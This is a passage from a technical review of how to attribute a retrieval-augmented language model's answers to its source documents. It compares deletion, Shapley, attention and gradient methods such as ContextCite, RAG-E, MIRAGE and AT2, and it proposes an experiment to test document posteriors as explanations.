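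One MuSiQue question asks for the birth date of a member of the Swedish pop group Ratata. The sentence with the date scored 18.64. The sentence that names Mauro Scocco as the group's singer scored only 0.11, although the question can't be answered without that connection. Another sentence also links him to Ratata, so the model could still make the connection if either sentence were deleted. Li and colleagues suggest that such rankings could help trace a model's reasoning across documents, but the trace can easily omit a step that the input supports twice.

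They also looked for the parts of the model that respond to the top-scoring sentence, examining both the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and the processing layers that follow them. They converted each part's output into a distribution over next tokens and compared the distributions with and without the sentence. The attention heads whose outputs changed most were mainly in the later layers.

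Several experiments check whether these parts matter. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads changed the model's predictions by an average divergence of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. But the results for random heads varied by 0.76, so some random choices probably had as large an effect. In another experiment, the researchers weakened the five highest-scoring parts whenever those parts seemed to be pushing the model away from its answer. The share of responses that contradicted the correct answer fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they weakened random parts. This is better evidence because it measures answers directly, but with 200 questions the improvement amounts to about ten answers. Another check compares two rankings of the layers, but the published correlation coefficients can't be interpreted because they lie between 6 and 9, and a correlation can't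 exceed 1.

The experiments show which parts of the model are sensitive to removing the top-scoring sentence. Even if those parts carry information from the documents, this doesn't show that a particular answer came from that sentence.

### Influence through retrieval and generation

A document can affect an answer only if the retriever finds it, so a full explanation would also cover why it was retrieved. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti et al., 2026) describes RAG-E, a method that explains both retrieval and generation. For the retriever, RAG-E replaces the words of the question or document with a marker for unknown words, then restores the real input in 100 small steps. It calculates each word's contribution by adding up how strongly the word affects the matching score across those steps. For the generator, it estimates a Shapley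 value for each document at each token. With ten documents, it uses 100 runs instead of 1,024, and it makes the estimates more stable by averaging many linear fits to different samples of those runs.

Randl and colleagues then compared the two stages for two retrievers and three generators. The retriever's top document was not among the three that most influenced the answer for 16% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset. With ten documents, this would happen about 70% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated, so the worst combinations did no better than chance.

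Retrieval rank is therefore a poor guide to influence in these systems, but some of its disagreement with Shapley rank may be noise. If the model can answer without the documents, every document has a Shapley value near zero, and their order means very little. If several passages from the same page contain the answer, their order may also be nearly arbitrary.

RAG-E's measure of agreement between the stages has a related problem. It divides each positive Shapley value by the total of the positive values, so that the shares add up to one, and counts a document as used if its share is at least 1.5 times an equal share. In one example, the retriever found nothing about the hymn *And did those feet in ancient time*. The model's answer mentioned this and named William Blake from memory. Any documents with small positive values would still get shares that add up to one, just as they would under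 a posterior. The original Shapley values are more informative in such a case because they can all be close to zero.

Randl and colleagues also found that Shapley-based scores were much more faithful than ContextCite's (about 0.72 compared with 0.38). Their test removes documents from most to least important, then in reverse, and measures the gap between the effects. However, the test evaluates each token of the response separately, and they used one set of ContextCite scores for the entire response. ContextCite can compute scores for any part of a response from the same runs, so the comparison probably understates how faithful ContextCite can be.

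### Unusual inputs, duplicates and cost

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence changes "He" from Charlie to John. A model may also respond oddly to an article with half its sentences missing, and its probabilities would then reflect the damaged text as well as the missing information.

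Removing whole documents avoids most of this, because retrieval systems routinely give models lists of different lengths. For a publisher thinking of withdrawing an article, deletion is the actual change being considered. Keeping the response fixed can still cause problems. One answer in Randl and colleagues' examples begins "According to Document 1". Removing that document could make those words less likely, or make them refer to a different document, even if the fact is still available.

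Duplicates are a more serious problem. In the example with the notice and its copy, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, and ARC-JSD would score both near zero. Li and colleagues propose telling users that an answer has little evidence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model must have answered from memory or received irrelevant passages. That warning would be wrong here, because the answer depends on a fact that the input states twice.

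ContextCite does better because some of its runs delete both copies. But its linear model assumes that each deletion has the same effect whatever else is missing. When fitted to all eight sets of the three museum documents, without LASSO's penalty, the model gives each copy a weight of 1.88. It predicts that removing one copy lowers the answer's probability from 0.96 to 0.79 and that removing both lowers it to 0.36. In fact, the probability stays at 0.90 when one copy is removed and falls to 0.20 when both are. The scores correctly identify the two copies, but they give a wrong prediction of the effect of withdrawing the notice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest setting aside a few deletions to check the predictions, which should reveal the error.

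Another solution is to find the copies first and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues tried this by covering up facts in long documents, using a program to find the copies. Covering every copy known to the researchers had a larger effect than covering only the listed source, and with three models, covering the copies the program found achieved 78% of that additional effect. Covering every place where a key phrase appeared worked at least as well but hid three times as much of the page, so some of its effect may have come from removing other useful information.

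Methods that test many combinations of sources handle duplicates better, but they need more runs and less natural inputs. Removing one document from ten leaves an ordinary list, while a typical ContextCite run keeps only half of the material. The extra computation is easier to manage because the runs can happen in parallel and are needed only when a user asks for an explanation. Once the runs for a response are complete, ContextCite can score any statement in it with little further computation.

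More runs don't help with answers that the model could also give from memory. Abbas and colleagues applied deletion methods to the claims from their value-replacement test, where they knew whether the model had followed the passages or its memory. Given one claim of each kind, leave-one-out ranked the two correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 runs was correct 51% of the time, compared with 54% for leave-one-out. This is probably because the model can still get the same value from memory or another passage after a deletion.

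Measuring the change only at the token with the disputed value helps more. When Abbas and colleagues removed all the passages, this raised the average to 79%, from 67% for the whole sentence. But the figure was only 65% among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages. They conclude that this signal mostly reflects what the model knows, which doesn't establish what it used.

### Comparison with document posteriors

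The table compares the methods for a response based on ten retrieved documents, where each document counts as one unit. The number of runs doesn't include the run that generates the response.

| Method | What the score measures | Extra model runs | Systems it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document posterior | Share of the ensemble's probability | None | Document ensembles |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one document | 10 | Any model with visible token probabilities |
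| ContextCite | Average effect over random deletions | 32 or more | Any model with visible token probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | Average effect over all orders | 1,023 | Any model with visible token probabilities |
| ARC-JSD | Change in all next-token probabilities | 10 | Models that reveal the full distribution |
| RAG-E | Shapley values, plus each word's effect on retrieval | About 100 | As for Shapley values, if the retriever's internals are accessible |

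Deletion's main advantage is that it works on models that combine documents. In the earlier museum and library example, it correctly identified the two pages the joint model needed, whereas the posterior favoured the bus timetable. Closed commercial models generally don't provide the probabilities these methods require, but a user can still remove a document, ask again and see whether the answer changes.

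A document ensemble could calculate exact Shapley values for ten documents with little extra computation, just as it can calculate leave-one-out effects. Its probability for any smaller list can be calculated from the single-document probabilities and the rescaled priors, so it needs only one additional run, for the empty list. With 50 documents there are too many possible lists to go through, but sampling them would take little computation.

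However, the results would describe the ensemble and could differ from those for a joint model that reads the same documents. The next table uses the three museum documents again, with equal priors for the ensemble and the same single-document probabilities for both systems.

| Document | Posterior in the ensemble | Shapley value in the ensemble | Shapley value in the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
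| Notice | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Copy | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Guidebook | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.10 |

The posterior and the Shapley values agree about the notice and its copy. The guidebook has a tenth of the weight in the ensemble but a negative Shapley value, because its run usually lowers the average. In the joint model, the guidebook helps slightly, since the model can ignore it whenever the model also has the notice.

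## Reading the model's internals: attention weights and MIRAGE

Deletion methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its intermediate values, and they have most often examined attention weights. At each token, every attention head gives each available position in the text a weight, then uses the weights to average vectors from those positions. Like document weights, attention weights are never negative, add up to one and are used to compute the output. Researchers often presented them as explanations, and the dispute that followed is the closest precedent for the question about document posteriors.

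### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence implies another. Most were BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions and compute a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns it into a prediction.

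Neither expectation held consistently. When Jain and Wallace removed one word at a time, the effects agreed only weakly with the attention weights, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset. They then replaced the weights and kept the rest of the network unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights suggested that the word "waste" was largely responsible for the prediction. They searched for alternative weights and found a set that pointed to "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words probably decide the positive cases and changing the weights did change the prediction.

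Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from replaced weights. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights inserted from outside don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a network that reduces 179 weighted vectors to one number can reach that number in many ways.

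They therefore trained complete alternative models to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processes every word by itself, to test whether they improved its predictions. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on two sets of hospital notes and two of film reviews.

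| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly not arbitrary, since they helped a model that had no part in producing them. But helping a different model identify important words only shows that the weights track something like relevance. The original model may still have used those words differently.

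Later work questioned how far either side's results extend. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an alternative model trained to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, tends to pick up the same patterns in the data, so such training could miss alternatives that exist. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and sentence inference. This weakens the argument from alternative weights in question answering, the main use of document weights, although a failed search doesn't prove that there are no alternatives.

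### What carries over to document weights

An ensemble can also reach the same prediction with different weights. Suppose an answer's probability is 0.9 given the first of three documents, 0.5 given the second and 0.1 given the third. Splitting the weight equally between the first and third gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and so does putting all of it on the second. Jain and Wallace would object that neither set of weights can be the explanation, because the other produces the same prediction.

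Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is stronger here than it was for attention, because an ensemble's priors and single-document predictions allow only one posterior under Bayes' rule. The two sets of weights would therefore belong to different ensembles, and each would accurately describe its own. Removing the first document would cut the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first ensemble but leave it unchanged in the second.

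The priors are less certain because they depend on training. In the earlier list where all three documents gave the answer a probability of 0.80, the priors were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Moving the 0.90 to the last document would not change the answer's probability or BERAG's training loss for that question. Two equally accurate versions of BERAG could therefore put most of the weight on different documents for the same answer. The leave-one-out effects would be zero in both versions, which is another reason to prefer them to the weights for determining what the answer depended on.

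The more important difference is that an ensemble's weights multiply complete predictions, while attention weights multiply internal vectors. Each prediction's probabilities add up to one, so a document with 1% of the weight can supply at most 0.01 of any token's probability. The vectors can be of any length, so a position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20 contributes more than twice as much to the average as one with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1. Later layers then transform the result, so no simple bound like the one for BERAG's pruning guarantees that a small attention weight has a small effect on the answer.

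In a BiLSTM, the vector at "waste" can also contain information from every other word in the review, so a high weight there doesn't mean that the information came from "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the poor correlations. In a simpler network that computes each word's vector from that word alone, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects was about 0.375 higher on average.

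A document ensemble resembles that simpler network because each run includes only one document. The network's result is good evidence that keeping sources separate makes weights more informative, although it concerns weights on words in small classifiers. The ensemble also separates documents only from each other, since each run still mixes its document with the model's parametric knowledge.

### Adding up attention by document

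Modern language models have hundreds of attention heads or more, spread over many layers, so there is no single attention weight for a document. Researchers have to choose which heads and layers to include, which words of the answer to start from, and whether to add or average over a document's tokens. In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how the result depends on such choices, the type of token, and the quality and position of the documents. They used their findings to rank, reorder and filter documents, which helped models use them better without further training. This improvement shows that attention contains useful information about documents, but weights that track only relevance could provide the same benefit.

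Position is a particular problem for attention weights. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, 2024) reports that models give more attention to the beginning and end of their input than to the middle, regardless of relevance. Subtracting an estimate of this bias made attention better at locating relevant documents. It also improved RAG performance on various tasks, by up to 15 percentage points over existing methods.

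Whether to correct for position depends on what the weights are meant to measure. A model that pays little attention to a document in the middle of the input may also make little use of it. Subtracting the effect of position would then make the weights a better measure of the document's relevance but a worse measure of how much the answer relied on it. This choice doesn't arise in BERAG because its documents have no order.

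Position is probably only one of several things that distort attention weights. Attention Sorting, a method from 2023, repeatedly moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the input, where many models make better use of them. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) found that correcting for position was not enough to make the repetition unnecessary. In *ReAttn*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe two further problems with ranking documents by attention. The weights favour documents that share words with the question, and they concentrate on a few tokens. The first problem resembles the case where citations pointed to unrelated articles because phrases had been planted in them.

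Much of the weight may also go to meaningless text. Many tokens of the answer give large weights to a punctuation mark or the marker at the start of the input, which researchers call an attention sink. The weights at each head must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even if nothing in the input is useful. REALM could assign spare weight to a labelled null document, but a person adding up attention has to recognise the sinks and remove them.

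### MIRAGE: which words needed the documents?

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced MIRAGE, which first checks whether each word of an answer depended on the documents at all. It works on a model that reads all its documents together, and has four steps:

1. Keep the answer fixed, and compute the model's next-token probabilities at each position with and without the documents. Select the tokens where the two distributions differ most.
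2. For each selected token, find the token that the model would have written there without the documents.
3. Measure how sensitive the gap between the probabilities of these two tokens is to each token in the documents.
4. Keep the document tokens with the highest scores, and cite the documents that contain them.

The first step measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

mᵢ = KL(Pᵢ with documents ‖ Pᵢ without documents)

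Suppose a model gives "five" a probability of 0.9 with the museum's documents and 0.15 without them. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is 1.4. If the documents about Germany raise the probability of "Berlin" only from 0.96 to 0.986, the divergence is about 0.01. MIRAGE could therefore leave "Berlin" without a citation, whereas document posteriors would still add up to one. Comparing the model's predictions with and without documents serves the same purpose as REALM's retrieval utility.

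The third step uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change after a tiny change in an input. If yᵢ is the token in the answer and yᵢ′ is the alternative from the second step, the score of document token j is

aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ [p(yᵢ) − p(yᵢ′)]‖

where ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to that token's vector and the bars give its length. Researchers call such scores saliency. Comparing two candidates focuses the score on why the model wrote "five" and not "six", for example, instead of on why it wrote a number. But a length is never negative, so the score can't show whether a document token raised or lowered the probability of "five". A tiny change to a vector is also not the same as removing a document.

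The formula also fails when the model would have written the same token without the documents. In that case, yᵢ and yᵢ′ are identical, so the difference is always zero and the third step has nothing to trace, even if the documents raised the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.95.

The result also depends on the threshold in the first step. One version of MIRAGE selects tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. This needs no labelled data, but the threshold is relative to each answer, so it can select a token even when every divergence is small. If a six-token answer comes from memory, with a divergence of 0.012 at "Berlin" and 0.001 at the other five tokens, the threshold is about 0.007 and MIRAGE still selects "Berlin". Another version uses human labels to set a fixed threshold, which avoids this problem but tunes the method to match human judgments.

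### MIRAGE's agreement with people and with self-citation

Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short questions and answers in five languages. They kept only the 1,144 test examples, about a quarter of the total, where the model reproduced the recorded answer, because gradients can explain an answer only if the model produces it. MIRAGE matched the human labels 86.7% of the time with the fixed threshold and 83.4% with the relative one. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether a document supports a statement scored 84.2% with English translations and 68.0% without them.

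The labels record whether each document supported the answer, so the comparison shows that MIRAGE finds supporting documents about as well as a program built for that purpose, but not that MIRAGE is faithful.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with self-citation, in which the model writes its own citations, on longer answers to questions from the forum *Explain Like I'm Five*. They had two models write answers with citations, then deleted the citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same text. The table shows results for the version of MIRAGE that kept the top 5% of document tokens.

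| Model | Citations by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | The model | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | The model | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's main advantage was in recall, where Zephyr and Llama 2 were easy to beat because they left 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences without a citation. The result may therefore not extend to models trained to cite, such as Command R+. The program that judges support also produced these scores, so they measure whether the citations were correct.

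One of Qi and colleagues' examples shows how easily the two standards are confused. In an answer about library alarms, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document explaining that entering a code stops a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count in its favour because the document doesn't support the claim. But Zephyr may well have taken the code and the keypad from that document and got its meaning wrong. If so, a faithful explanation of the error would name the document, and MIRAGE missed it. Removing the document and checking whether the keypad disappears from the answer would help settle this.

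### When human labels and removal disagree

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, tested several such methods against human labels and removal. Their basic method averages attention over the heads in one middle layer. For each token in the answer, it keeps the two prompt tokens with the most attention and discards isolated ones, which are often attention sinks. The passage with the highest total is the predicted source. An extended version adds the scores of grammatically related words, so the score for "one" in "earned one million dollars in 2012" also includes the scores for "earned" and "2012".

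The table gives results for Qwen2 7B on QuoteSum, a dataset of questions with several passages each. The last column shows how far the log-probability of the answer's words fell when the researchers removed the predicted passage.

| Method | Matches the human label | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | – | 0.81 |
| Basic attention | 79.4% | 4.08 |
| Saliency, as in MIRAGE | 71.3% | 5.70 |
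| Attention with grammar | 93.3% | 6.17 |
| Passage with the largest drop | – | 6.41 |

Basic attention matched the human labels more often than saliency did, but the passages it chose mattered less to the model. The same reversal occurred on a second dataset, and with Llama 2 7B on both datasets. The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because the labels belong to the datasets' answers and the drops to the models' own. Still, the reversal is a clear reason not to use relevance labels to choose the more faithful of two methods, and BERAG's published scores for its weights depend on such labels.

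The extended method came close to the largest possible drop, but it did equally well when the attention came from a different model. For Qwen2's answers, the average drop was 6.17 with Qwen2's own attention and 6.18 with Llama 2's. Ding and colleagues present this as flexibility, which is useful when the original model is closed. The result also suggests that the method mostly matches the answer's wording to the passages, as Hindsight's guide did, instead of detecting anything specific to how Qwen2 produced the answer.

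Matching works well on these datasets because their answers largely copy the passages. The removal test also used only words that MIRAGE's first step had identified as depending on the documents. This excludes most cases where the model answers from memory, when a matching passage is least likely to be the source.

### AT2: learning what attention predicts

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that some attention heads are more informative than others, a difference that averaging over heads ignores. They asked the model Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a football player's shortest field goal, and it replied that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weights to these three distances in the match report, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

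Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a source s, such as a sentence or a document, is

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer's, and θₗₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, AT2 makes random deletions like ContextCite's and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict their effects as well as possible. ContextCite fits new weights for every answer, whereas AT2 fits one set of coefficients for the whole model and reuses it.

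Training AT2 took 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 deletions for each of 2,000 examples. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per answer, so it reaches the same total after about 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of a single run. On the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score, it performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for each answer. It also did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging the attention gave poor results. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

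This is the best evidence that attention can help explain an answer, and it supports part of each side's case in the 2019 dispute. The weights contain information about what the model depends on, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed thousands of deletions to learn how to extract it. A document ensemble needs no such training, because the leave-one-out formula uses its priors and posteriors to calculate the exact effect of removing each document. AT2 learns from deletions, so it also has the same trouble as deletion methods with duplicated facts and with facts the model can produce without the documents.

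## An experiment that would test the posterior as an explanation

The leave-one-out formula gives the exact effect of removing a document from an ensemble on the probability of an answer the system has already written, but it can't show whether the system would have written a different answer without that document. Chen and colleagues report no experiment that tests BERAG's weights by removing or editing documents, and no one else appears to have published one on a system of this kind. The design below is a proposal, although researchers have already used most of its parts on other systems.

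The experiment tests whether a document with a higher posterior makes more difference to the answer. BERAG's training method doesn't require images, so researchers could apply it to a text model and use existing sets of edited passages. They should turn pruning off so that every document's run continues to the end of the answer.

### What stored likelihoods can and can't show

Two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark parts of a text as the evidence for a prediction. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its original prediction when it reads the text x, and let e be the marked evidence. Then

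comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without e)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(e)

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the evidence makes the prediction much less probable. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the evidence alone supports the prediction almost as well as the whole text does. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each score over several amounts of evidence, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and compared the results with those from a random ordering. They also tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of changing the input. On film reviews, attention matched human-marked evidence better than LIME did (0.417 to 0.280), but LIME's choices had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 to 0.129, with 0.058 for random choices).

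They didn't apply these measures to models that select a snippet and then predict from it alone, which they regard as faithful by construction. A document ensemble shouldn't be exempt, because the model can also answer from memory in each run.

For a fixed answer, an ensemble can supply both scores without running the model again. Let aₖ be the prior of document k and Lₖ the probability that its run gives the full answer. For any set S of the documents, the ensemble's probability is

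P(y | S) = Σ aₖLₖ / Σ aₖ

where both sums cover only the documents in S. Exact Shapley values need only the same sums and one run with an empty document.

This convenience makes it easy to design a circular test. If a document has prior a and posterior r, and the ensemble gives the answer a probability of P, the two scores for that document are

comprehensiveness = P · (r − a) / (1 − a)

sufficiency = P · (a − r) / a

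The posterior and the removal effect can both be computed from numbers the system already has. If all the priors are equal, ranking documents by posterior gives the same order as ranking them by removal effect. The rank correlation would be 1 even for an untrained model, so a high correlation is not evidence of faithfulness.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) handles a similar problem well. One of its checks compared an attribution score with a measure of word overlap that is itself a component of the score. The two agreed on all ten pairs of answers, but the paper treats this as a check of internal consistency, not as validation.

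An informative test therefore has to edit a document or let the system write a new answer, because the stored numbers don't determine the result of either. Questions the model can answer from memory are informative even with a fixed answer. The algebra shows that a document can have a high weight and no effect, but only an experiment can show how often this happens.

### Why the system has to answer again

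Holding the answer fixed can even give the wrong direction. One of Nematov and colleagues' questions asks about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil, a fictional country. One page gives Savrak as the capital, and another gives the weather in Savrak as sunny. Suppose a BERAG-type ensemble has these two pages, each with a prior of 0.5, and writes "Savrak, sunny". The numbers in the table are invented.

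| Next word | Probability given the capital page | Probability given the weather page | Ensemble's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Savrak" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "sunny", after "Savrak" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| "rainy", after "Savrak" | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

After "Savrak", the capital page has 90% of the weight, so the ensemble's probabilities for the weather are close to the model's guesses from that page alone. Removing the weather page raises the probability of the full answer from 0.50 × 0.27 = 0.135 to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. But if the system answers again without that page, it writes "rainy", which has a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the original weather word.

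The weather page was the only source for "sunny", but its leave-one-out effect on the full answer has the wrong sign because the model predicted "Savrak" poorly from that page. Removing the page lowers the probability of "sunny" from 0.27 to 0.20, so the effect on that word alone has the right sign. The experiment should therefore record the change in log-probability both for the full answer and for the words that state the fact. It should also record whether a newly generated answer still contains the fact.

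If the system picks tokens at random, a single new answer may differ by chance. *Did the Model Use That?* therefore samples four answers without the item in question. It counts the item as influential if the original answer matched the one the item supports and at most one of the four new answers does. It counts the item as having no influence if three or four match, and leaves cases with two matches unscored. This rule could work for BERAG, because Chen and colleagues found that random sampling performed about as well as always choosing the most probable token.

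Writing new answers takes more computation than doing arithmetic on stored numbers, but the system can reuse what the other runs already computed for their documents and process only the new words.

### Four groups of questions

A weight of 0.9 is useful to a reader only if it means about the same thing for every question. The experiment therefore needs questions whose answers depend on the documents in different ways.

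In the known-fact group, a document states a fact that the model can also recall without documents. The researchers should check this on the fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning may change what it can recall. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if the model gave the expected answer with no passage.

In the invented-fact group, one document states a fact about a fictional person or place. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generated such passages and confirmed that the model could answer only at chance without them. The questions also need to be as hard as those about known facts. *MemoReason* (2026) builds real and fictitious versions of each document from the same template, so their structure and reasoning match. Comparing two unrelated datasets would mix the effect of memory with differences in difficulty.

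In the duplicate group, two documents state the same invented fact. Half of the pairs should use the same wording and half different wording, because a copy can gain weight through its style alone. Nematov and colleagues wrote 20 questions with near-duplicates, enough to find examples but too few to measure rates. With 400 questions in each group, the margin of error for a measured rate would be about five percentage points.

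The two-document group consists of questions like the one about Suvsambil. These questions should require the system to state both facts, so that its runs can share them through the text. Researchers could also adapt existing questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) edits passages from HotpotQA to break the connection between two facts while preserving the rest.

Using only invented or false facts would be easier, but it could make a poor explanation look good. *Did the Model Use That?* tested a simple rule that credits a user's suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. On wrong suggestions, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing scores 0.50), because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influences them. On correct suggestions, the rule was close to chance for the Qwen models. A document weight that tracks only agreement would likewise do well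 on false facts, but the known-fact group would show that it is a poor explanation.

### Four interventions and their predictions

For each question, the researchers record the weights and the answer, then make four separate changes to the documents. The table lists what should happen if a high posterior means the answer depends on the document.

| Change | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
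|---|---|---|
| Delete the document with the highest weight | The higher its weight, the more often the answer changes | Answers with a high top weight change no more often than after deleting a random document |
| Keep only that document | The answer stays the same if the weight was near 1 | The answer often changes anyway |
| Change the fact stated in that document | The answer changes to the new fact | The original answer remains although the document had most of the weight |
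| Add an irrelevant document | The answer stays the same and the new document gets little weight | The new document gets substantial weight for an answer it doesn't support |

The most important comparison is how often deleting the top-weighted document changes answers about known and invented facts when the top weights are the same. If deleting documents with a weight above 0.8 changes 90% of the answers about invented facts but only 10% of those about known facts, a reader can't tell whether an answer depended on a document with a weight of 0.9 without knowing whether the model learned the fact in training. The posterior would then fail as a general measure of counterfactual reliance, even if it worked perfectly for invented facts.

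With duplicates, each copy should have roughly half the weight, and the answer should change only if both are deleted. If one copy has a weight of 0.95 but deleting it changes nothing, that would be evidence against the posterior as an explanation. In the two-document group, deleting either source should change the answer, so a weight near zero on either one would also be evidence against it. The random deletions in the table are necessary because BERAG's standard training always includes a supporting document, and the system may respond oddly to any list without one.

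**Keeping one document.** Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026) ran a similar test of their own influence score in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*. From five documents, they generated one answer using the two with the highest scores and another using the other three. Judges consistently found the first more similar to the original answer. In another test, they planted a false document that led the model to a wrong answer, and their score ranked it first in 86% of cases. But asking the model to identify the document worked 73% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Finding a planted falsehood may therefore be too easy a test to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

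If a document has almost all the weight from the start, the pruning bound means dropping the others will rarely change the answer. The researchers should report these cases separately from those where the weight rose during the answer. Chen and colleagues caution that their training isn't intended for single documents, so a second version of the test could replace the other documents with unrelated ones instead of removing them.

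Trinh and colleagues measured accuracy with all the context, with none, with only the top-scoring parts, and with those parts removed. They divided the changes in accuracy by the total improvement from the context, which makes different models easier to compare. But when a model already answers correctly without the context, the improvement is close to zero and the ratio becomes meaningless. The proposed experiment should therefore report the rates without this division.

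**Changing the fact** is a test that Wallat and colleagues proposed for citations but didn't run. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) supplies the original passage, an altered one and the answer that each supports. *Encode Once, Answer Many* makes two copies of a passage with different invented values, so the model can't have memorised either value.

For known facts, the result may depend heavily on the choice of questions. On one set of 120 questions, Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the altered passage 75 times and kept its remembered answer 37 times. On another set, it followed the passage 94% of the time. When they randomly shuffled the words of the altered passages, the model still gave the altered answer in 32% of cases, compared with 64% when the words were in order. Some answers may therefore change just because the passage contains a new name. The proposed experiment should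 include shuffled passages to measure this.

In an ensemble, the other documents can keep the answer the same even when the edited passage changes the output of its own run. Suppose a passage that names Paris has a prior of 0.5, and the researchers change the name to Rome. That passage's run now gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.05, while the other runs, which rely on the model's memory, give "Paris" 0.95 and "Rome" 0.01. The ensemble gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50 and "Rome" 0.46, so it still writes "Paris". The researchers therefore need to record what the edited passage's run would have written alone. They also need to recompute the passage's prior, because the edit may change it.

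Yu and colleagues point out that even if the answer changes to "Rome", this doesn't show where the original answer came from. The edit therefore can't replace deletion for the known-fact group.

Edits are especially useful in the two-document group. The Suvsambil question comes with another page stating that the weather in Tentak is cloudy. If the researchers change the capital from Savrak to Tentak, a system that combines the pages should answer "Tentak, cloudy". This edit tests whether the system uses the capital page, and the system still has all the information it needs to answer.

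Adding a document to an ensemble with a fixed answer can't change the ratio between the other documents' weights, so finding their order unchanged is not evidence of faithfulness. The test should instead measure how much weight the new document gets and whether the system writes a different answer. Planting a phrase from the answer in the new document, as in the Command R+ experiment, would make the test harder to pass.

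The rate at which answers change is also a baseline for the other interventions. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an unrelated passage, it kept its remembered answer for only 88.5% of 113 questions. A deletion that changes 10% of answers might therefore reflect only the model's sensitivity to any change in its input.

### Comparing the posterior with other scores

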